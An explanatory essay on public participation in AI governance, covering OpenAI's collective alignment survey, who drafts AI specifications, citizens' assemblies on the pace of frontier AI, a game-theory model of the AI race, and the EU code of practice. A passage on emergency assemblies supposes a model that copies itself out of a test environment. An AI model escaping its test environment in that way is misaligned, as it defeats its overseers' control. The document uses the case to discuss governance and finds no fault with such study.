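OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of writing principles. Its early pilot studies, with about 1,000 people, informed some of the changes that *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced in February. *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a fuller study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking.

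The participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They mostly agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

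The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read it. The model may sometimes have ranked answers by what people tend to like rather than by what the Spec says.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted amendments and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations and drafted amendments by hand. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

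The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report that OpenAI adopted a change on political content written for a broad audience but declined to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI said it was concerned that permissive rules might enable mass manipulation, a risk that participants had no reason to consider when they judged one answer at a time. It also noted that participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

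These are good reasons. A tailored campaign letter looks harmless to someone who sees only one, but much less so to a company that could end up producing ten million. But OpenAI could have told the participants its objections and asked whether they still wanted the change. It didn't do this or show them its final proposals.

OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt a change to a rule the higher that rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. The highest rules include those against helping with catastrophic harm. It makes sense not to let a survey of a thousand people loosen a rule about biological weapons, but this approach gives the public the least influence over the part of the document that matters most for existential risk, even when people want a stricter rule.

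### Who wrote the current specifications

The public had no vote on either company's current specification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. It does not credit a public panel. The online version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

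People outside the company can still comment. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said it hoped that an external community would arise to critique such documents. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommended that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, though Anthropic is free to ignore them. The company has also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, but the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses their answers to illustrate the benefits of AI, not to explain how the rules were drafted.

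OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values around which the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits both have set.

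OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the drafting an "open internal process". Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment or propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of updates, alongside problems found internally, changes in safety policy, and new products. OpenAI says many changes have come from such feedback, so the public has some influence. But only employees can take part in the drafting, and they are not obliged to adopt anything the public proposes.

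A specification also leaves out decisions that may matter more than how the model behaves. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses the US military's use of Claude. By multiple accounts, Claude was still the main AI tool of US Central Command during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, where it helped to assess intelligence and identify targets. The government had already banned the model, but it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. The article credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any major AI company had before, but sees reliance on such resistance as the problem. It argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI picks bombing targets, so that the answer does not depend on one chief executive's courage. Having the public write Claude's constitution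 might not have helped, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

### Other points at which people could decide

The two companies asked the public only about the stage of development at which a model acquires its values. Bachmann and colleagues match each stage with a type of collective decision that social choice theorists have studied. Before anyone builds a system, people could choose which tests it must pass, much as voters elect a committee, and then set the pass marks.

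For the pass marks, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median. Suppose five patients say how many cancers in a thousand the hospital's scan reader should be allowed to miss, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20. The average is 5.6 but the median is 2. If the last patient had said 200 to raise the limit, the average would have been 41.6 and the median would still have been 2.

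People could also decide together what mix of data a model learns from and which kinds to exclude. Privacy law gives them a weaker power, since it mostly lets each person decide only about their own data. When annotators disagree about whether a comment is insulting, developers usually train on the majority's label. They could instead train on the full split of labels, so that the model learns, for example, that 30% of annotators disagreed with the majority. Model architecture is too technical for most voters to choose, but they could veto designs that use too much energy. Once the system is ready, people could judge whether it meets the standards set for it. They would have to decide in advance what the system does when its principles conflict, because nobody can hold a vote on every answer.

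Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI because it offers no formal guarantees and ignores established results in social choice theory. They would treat a constitution as an elected committee whose members are values, which could give minorities more influence. Polis scores each statement separately, so the constitution fills up with statements that both groups like. A proportional rule selects the principles as a set, so if there were ten, the group of 20 in the example above could choose about two of them, even if the group of 80 liked neither. This is not obviously better. Voters can tolerate a small party's member in a parliament of hundreds, but a principle that most users dislike could affect every conversation they have with the model.

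Bachmann and colleagues also propose a simple check that compares a system's answers with and without the public's input. If people prefer the answers produced without their input, something has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison between their two models, but they used hired raters instead of the people who had written the constitution.

### Whether participation is worth its cost

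The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that the arguments for wider participation are weak. Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his case and reply to it in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024). Participation takes money and time, and it may produce worse decisions. Himmelreich thinks these drawbacks are justified when something coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation, and he denies that AI does any of this by itself. A court that uses AI in sentencing is coercive, but it was already coercive before it used AI. He would rather make existing administrative and executive institutions more democratic than add new participatory processes to the design of AI.

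Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that public participation takes a lot of resources, and they want representative groups to take part instead of everybody. But they reject two of Himmelreich's claims. They argue that AI does coerce people in a broad sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out of all three. They also argue that we can't blame AI's effects on society alone, since a developer who decides what counts as "fair" builds that decision into the system and so into people's lives.

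The reply shows that AI needs some public authority over it, but not that the public must participate in its design. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and most are content to leave it to a regulator. But Himmelreich's proposal has a gap too, because company employees, rather than legislatures or agencies, wrote the current specifications. Until a public institution takes over the job, the practical alternative to consulting the public is usually to write the rules without it. The cost objection is also weak against exercises as small as these two. An online vote by a thousand people costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and the model trained on their principles lost no measurable ability. The objection is stronger against longer processes, in which participants hear evidence and argue with one another.

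Critics also complain that company exercises are purely advisory. Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss "participation-washing", in which a company uses consultation to make its plans look legitimate. They argue that people with real power could refuse to have a system developed at all, which participants can seldom do. They want to give participation "teeth" through regulation and outside audits, and to explore other ways of owning AI companies. Both exercises were at L1 of the Democracy Levels framework with respect to the companies' products, because each company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

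That is what Kulveit and colleagues' argument would predict, but it is weak evidence for the argument, because companies might have many other reasons to keep such decisions to themselves. A survey can still improve a rule when the company did not know what people wanted, as may have happened with disability, but it is much less useful when the company already knows and has a commercial reason to refuse.

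## Citizens' assemblies on the pace of AI development

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked its thousand participants how fast it should build more capable models. Pollsters have asked the wider public about pace, and most Americans would prefer a slower one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently.

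These large majorities don't settle what a government should do. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. People could support that pause because they fear extinction or because they dislike a building site near their home. They didn't have to say how long it should last, what would end it, or whether it should go ahead if China refused to join. President Trump has refused a slowdown on that last ground, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

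A *citizens' assembly* is one way to find out what people would think if they had time to work through such questions. Organisers choose a group by lottery to mirror a population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

### How an assembly works

Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*. They usually begin by inviting a large random sample of people. Most ignore the invitation, and those who accept tend to be older and more interested in politics. The organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, stratified by quotas for traits such as age, sex and region. For example, if 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and under-35s make up 30% of the population but only 100 of the volunteers, the under-35s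 get 30 seats. A young volunteer then has a 30% chance of a place and an older one about 8%. Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers count. If people who distrust technology ignore the invitation, the assembly will have too few of them in every age group.

Members then receive briefing papers and question experts who disagree with one another. They discuss what they have heard in groups of about ten, with a facilitator who encourages quieter members to speak. At the end they vote on recommendations.

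What happens to an assembly's recommendations depends on the terms that the government has accepted. Ireland's parliament required the government to answer each recommendation of the assembly whose advice led to the 2018 referendum on abortion, but the government could have answered with a refusal. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter" and then dropped or weakened many of them. Youngs (2026), in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies*, judges that this kind of participative democracy is firmly established in Europe but needs a radically new phase to have a more far-reaching impact.

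Deliberation can change people's answers, which is its main advantage over a poll. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes an experiment on the use of AI in three public decisions: where to settle refugees, how to move people from welfare into work, and whom to release on parole. The researchers surveyed participants before and after they deliberated and compared them with a control group to rule out changes in the news as an explanation. Participants became more supportive of using AI once they knew more about each case. Cremer and Kemp expect people to grow more cautious when they study a risk together, but these participants grew less cautious. The result may not carry over to frontier AI, because parole software can't cause human extinction. Even so, people who want an assembly because the polls favour a slowdown may find that it disagrees with the polls.

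### Assemblies that have discussed AI

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes an online assembly held on 23 March 2024 on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", by dealing with problems such as false news and forged videos. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages at random and got 1,760 valid responses, or fewer than one in a hundred. The organisers chose 447 of the respondents, who took part in 44 groups. Seven scholars and experts advised on the reading materials and suggested which experts the public should hear. The members roughly matched the population in age, sex and region, and Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has described them as a mirror of the population. However, 12 of the 44 groups were made up of digital practitioners, some of whom may have had a professional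 interest in the outcome.

The members discussed how platforms should use AI to detect threats, help users and raise standards, and whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. They wanted some of each. They also proposed heavy fines, published criteria for evaluating AI systems, and the suspension of any system found to damage information integrity until it had been reviewed and improved. A Japanese-language note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes the ministry's figures on how opinion changed. After deliberating, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility, down 3.2 points, and 85.5% supported substantial fines, down 4.4 points. An ordinary poll would have given nearly the same answers to these two questions for much less money. The assembly was more useful for the details, such as what should happen to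 a harmful system while it is being reviewed and improved.

An AI system helped run each discussion by showing transcripts, encouraging quiet members and cutting off interruptions after five seconds. Tang says the only rule was that each table had to find something everyone could live with, so the most drastic proposals never got beyond the table. This matters for the pace of AI because a pause is a drastic proposal. Suppose one person in ten could not live with a pause and nobody changes their mind. The chance that a random table of ten contains no such person is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the pause would fail at nearly two tables in three even though 90% of the population could accept it.

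In April 2024 the ministry discussed the citizens' opinions with international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would ban fraudulent advertisements from online platforms and require labels on advertisements that used deepfakes of real people. Tang reports that 85% of the assembly agreed to the final package, that several parties supported legislation, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. The assembly may well have helped, although its recommendations were advisory and the platforms had to obey the law. The cabinet had already proposed the draft when the ministry published its report, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much of the fall the assembly caused.

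Tang says the ministry held another assembly on the use of AI in the public sector and that Taiwan now consults the people affected by each category of AI risk. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, about sixty of its residents, drawn by lot, spent three weekends on AI and gave non-binding advice on European policy. A larger EU panel ended in November 2026. *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. Their three sessions covered AI, social media, inequality, crisis preparedness and several other subjects, so they can't have spent much time on AI. None of these assemblies was convened to consider the pace of frontier AI development.

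Attempts at a worldwide assembly are at an earlier stage. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for one alongside local assemblies. By March 2025 organisers were setting up a Global Citizens' Assembly, but its initial focus was climate change and that year's UN climate summit (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*).

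The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring local assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, with the non-profit Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* reproduces its white paper's argument that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected help shape it. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. These proposals concern how to consult people and do not yet include findings about what people want.

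A quicker option might be to use existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several designs for global participation, including one in which an expert body would pay existing assemblies to take on AI questions. A standing assembly on climate change, for example, could consider AI's environmental impact.

### Landemore and Tang's proposal

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry should pace frontier development, a few weeks after more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies can't just agree to do so, because they are racing each other and the United States is racing China. The two races are linked, since American companies and officials oppose binding rules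 mainly by saying that China would win, an excuse they would lose if the international race ended.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang think each side would slow down without a world regulator if it could be confident that the other was doing the same. That confidence requires verification and a witness everybody believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, would have little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness, one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

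Choosing assembly members by lottery can reduce conflicts of interest. An American inspector may hope to work for an AI company one day, and a Chinese inspector may answer to a ministry. A nurse from Nairobi chosen by lottery probably has neither problem, but she could not tell whether a company had secretly started a large training run. Someone with technical training would have to investigate, and the assembly would have to decide whether to believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what different audits can and cannot conclude, and asks for credible oversight of the auditors. An assembly could plausibly provide some of that oversight, and it could set the thresholds that companies now set for themselves.

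It matters who would convene such a body and what would happen if a government ignored it. Landemore had addressed both points a month earlier in a plan of her own, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has a different purpose, which is to write a global constitution for AI, and it has three tiers:

- Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft.
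- People from around the world would then deliberate online with one another, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

In Landemore's view, the United Nations would be the natural convener of that last assembly, and governments would have to provide official standing, money and a commitment to act. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the constitution could not be enforced by any court, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who violated it would damage their reputations. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Landemore concedes that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily.

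Exclusion from chip supplies would be a real sanction, but the citizens' assembly could only ask the countries and companies that control the chips to impose it. If the UN also convened the assembly on pacing, the assembly's independence would be open to question because the UN's members are governments. But the UN General Assembly could set up the citizens' assembly without facing an American or Chinese veto.

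### Whether the race is a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's case for a witness depends on the claim that the AI race is what game theorists call a *stag hunt*, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare to a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country could gain by continuing to race.

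Invented numbers show how this works with two players. The last row changes one payoff so that a player gains an advantage by racing while the other paces.

| What a player gets | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, if a lone racer gains an advantage | 5 | 3 |

If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing in the stag hunt is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so a player should pace only if *p* is at least 75%. A credible witness could change a player's choice by raising their confidence that the rival will pace from 60% to 90%. Coordination is harder with more players. If four rivals must all hold back and each is 90% likely to do so independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is below the 75% threshold.

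With the payoffs in the last row, racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a player who is certain that its rival will pace does better by racing, because 5 is more than 4. Both players therefore race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone doesn't solve it, because a player still has an incentive to race after a witness proves that its rival is pacing.

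A penalty could solve it. If racing carries an expected penalty of 1.5, racing against a rival that paces is worth 3.5, and the 75% threshold returns. Inspection could also work without a penalty if it were fast enough. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating a quarter of the way through and starts racing too. The cheater gets 5 for a quarter of the time and 3 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 from pacing. The cheated player gets 2.25 instead of 0, so trusting the other side is less dangerous, and the threshold falls to 60%. Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, provided that the cheated player can catch up.

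The main disagreement is over whether it could catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, inspectors who discover the cheating too late are useless, and 5 is far too low a figure for the winner. Landemore and Tang assume instead that a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who believes that should put the value of racing alone well below 4.

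The participants in the race, then, are probably playing different games. A company head who fears extinction may be in a stag hunt with a president who thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one such president is enough to make cooperation fail. Trump's remark suggests that the contest between governments is now closer to the prisoner's dilemma. An assembly might do more good by persuading leaders that the winner would be in danger too than by telling them whether their rivals are keeping a promise.

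Tang seemed less confident in assurance eight days before the joint essay. Tang (2026) argued in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that under voluntary commitments, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that shared rules are needed to break the deadlock. Tang's example was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which set a date for ending the use of harmful refrigerants. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so it offered more than assurance.

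Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a more traditional agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification because the parties don't trust one another. Both designs need inspectors, but in this one governments make the agreement and don't need a citizens' assembly.

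### Whether an assembly could do the job

As Bogiatzis-Gibbons pointed out, an assembly's members can decide on values without voting on technical measures. But someone still has to turn their answer into a rule that inspectors can check, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. If members say "nothing that could escape human control", the experts who choose the number will make much of the decision. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, suggests a scale that lay people could apply, with AI tools ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let safe tools such as translation keep accelerating, and move computing power to them from the unknown territory beyond the rockets. Separating the tools this way is hard because the same general-purpose model may translate a letter and break into a computer network.

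The choice of witnesses could decide the outcome before members arrive. A panel with five researchers who worry about losing control of AI and one who doesn't would probably lead to different recommendations from a panel with the proportions reversed. It would help to let each side choose its own experts and let members call more. AI summaries could also skew the outcome. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models debate one another to produce a record of their disagreements, but admits that a small number of companies would still control the models. Those companies would have a conflict of interest, since their models would be summarising arguments for slowing their own work.

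Assemblies also take months to organise. Landemore's first tier is meant to solve this, but it leaves out the deliberation. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a better approach for emergencies. An assembly could set limits in advance, officials could act quickly within them, and an assembly could review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Members might decide in January that a company must stop training any model that copies itself out of a test environment. If a model did so in June, officials could enforce the rule within a day, without reconvening the assembly.

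The lack of sanctions is harder to fix. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that online participation can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to it. Assembly members can't withhold labour or anything else a company needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should focus less on temporary assemblies and more on how enduring publics shape collective behaviour. That criticism has some force here, since a disbanded assembly can't punish a government for ignoring it, while voters can. In October 2026 DemocracyNext suggested that the European Union could legally enforce a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI. This could make the assembly's decisions binding on companies that want to sell in Europe, but not on a Chinese or American military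 programme.

No sanction would solve the problem of members from authoritarian states. Such a member may fear punishment for what she says, or her government may have chosen her. The US government would then have reason to doubt her testimony, though she is meant to be a witness all sides can believe. Secret ballots would protect her vote but not her remarks in a group of ten. Landemore's first tier also relies on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose makers do not offer them in mainland China, home to about a sixth of humanity.

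China has allowed public deliberation on smaller matters. In 2005 officials in the township of Zeguo let a random sample of residents rank local building projects, and largely followed the ranking. But the officials chose the question, and it didn't involve a race the national government feared losing. Beijing might find it easier to admit foreign inspectors than to let its citizens speak freely to a world assembly. The Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1987, when it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile sites.

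## How the EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies that sell AI models in Europe. It covers *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers whose models pose *systemic risk*. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act currently presumes that a model is powerful enough to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks such as loss of control, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

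The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what a good risk assessment contains. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of this detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models pose systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must show some other way that it meets them.

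### Who took part in the drafting

In July 2024, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI, called for participants. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September, including AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics and campaign groups. More than 1,400 had taken part by the end of the process. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants selected themselves, so most probably had a professional interest in the outcome.

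The AI Office picked thirteen independent experts to write the text and required them to have no financial interests in the matter. The experts led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how companies should govern them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about its dangers, chaired the technical group.

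Participants could comment in meetings and in writing, but they had little time. The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and stopped taking comments two weeks later. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on that draft. The second draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts warned that they might not have got to the passages they had left unchanged. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced a third draft on 11 March and invited comments until 30 March. The final text was due by 2 May and came out ten weeks late. By then the experts had received more than 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops.

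For participants, the process was L1 on the Democracy Levels scale. The experts could disregard any comment, and the finished code needed approval only from the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission also says it has no power to assess individual elements of the code. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, has asked it to clarify that position. If the Commission is right, participants who lost an argument with the experts could not ask it to correct individual clauses.

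### How discrimination came off the mandatory list

One of the fiercest arguments was about which risks developers must assess. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and other experts, listed six: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Later drafts treated discrimination very differently from loss of control.

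| Text | Large-scale discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Mandatory, though sources disagree | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Mandatory |
| Final code, July 2025 | Each company decides whether the risk is systemic | Mandatory |

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates the downgrade of discrimination to the second draft, which introduced a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, dates it to the third draft, in March. March is more plausible, because Google and Microsoft lobbied for the downgrade after the weaker category appeared, and they would have had no reason to do so if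 discrimination had already been in it. Both companies made the request in identical wording in confidential papers to member states. Under the third draft, developers had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The papers show that the two companies wanted the change and soon got it, but not that they caused it. The experts may have had a legal reason for it. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, suggests that they read the Act narrowly, so that a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it. Discrimination might not count under that reading, because a company can screen job applicants unfairly with quite a simple model, whereas designing a new virus may take a very advanced one. CDT objects that the Act's preamble gives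 discrimination as an example of systemic risk.

Supporters of the third draft also argued that it would be easy to comply with, because many companies already used a similar safety framework. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replies that all but one of the company frameworks cited in support of the draft neglected human rights. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also complained, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) to the commissioner responsible for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary". They said they had never intended this.

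The protesters got part of what they wanted. The final code has no optional list. It names four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and requires signatories to consider whether others, including risks to fundamental rights, are systemic. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add discrimination to the four. The four also exclude automated AI research, which the first draft listed separately.

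The dispute over discrimination probably did little to weaken the code against existential risk, since loss of control was mandatory throughout. Two other changes matter more. The first draft would have required developers to send the AI Office their safety reports before making decisions that depended on them, and it included protections for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger point out that the final code drops those protections and doesn't require a full report until the developer releases the model. The code still requires outside evaluators to test new models, except those that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply.

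### The complaint about privileged access

From October 2024, developers attended separate workshops with the experts. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to developers. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it, and the AI Office promised to share minutes with everyone else.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen US companies were on the invitation list, nearly half of the total. Other participants had to submit questions in advance through an app, where people could vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves during meetings, and they reacted to speakers with emojis. Insiders said they never received the promised minutes. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one attendee said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible. In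 *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but the experts did not make decisions by majority vote.

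The Commission denied the charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that nobody received any "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". This seems to conflict with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for developers. The Commission could have argued more convincingly that people who write rules for a technical process must ask the companies that run it what is feasible. That argument would justify the workshops, but not a failure to share the minutes.

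The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that one of them, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and another belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultancies reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have influenced what the experts noticed. A professor of public management whom the group consulted thought the ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict of interest, but might still be a problem for democracy.

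Other observers were less critical. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some campaigners praised the process as inclusive, though they found it too fast and too technical for many people to join. Torchio and Goodger judge that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully but became less open around the time of the third draft. But Eunews reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process because the third draft contained no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information.

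Developers also had leverage that the campaigners lacked, because they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to do so unless the text changed significantly, and the US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The Commission could have imposed common rules of its own if the code had proved inadequate, but it clearly preferred a text that companies would accept. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that institutions serve those they need. However, companies were lobbying effectively long before they had AI, and ordinary lobbying explains these events just as well.

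### Signatures and sanctions

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

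For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat companies that signed the code as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. This period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties against developers of general-purpose models, whether they had signed or not. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

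For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Suppose it is considering skipping some tests to release a model before a rival does, and it estimates a 10% chance of the maximum fine. The expected cost is €120 million, which it might well accept. Losing access to a market of about 450 million people would be harder to absorb.

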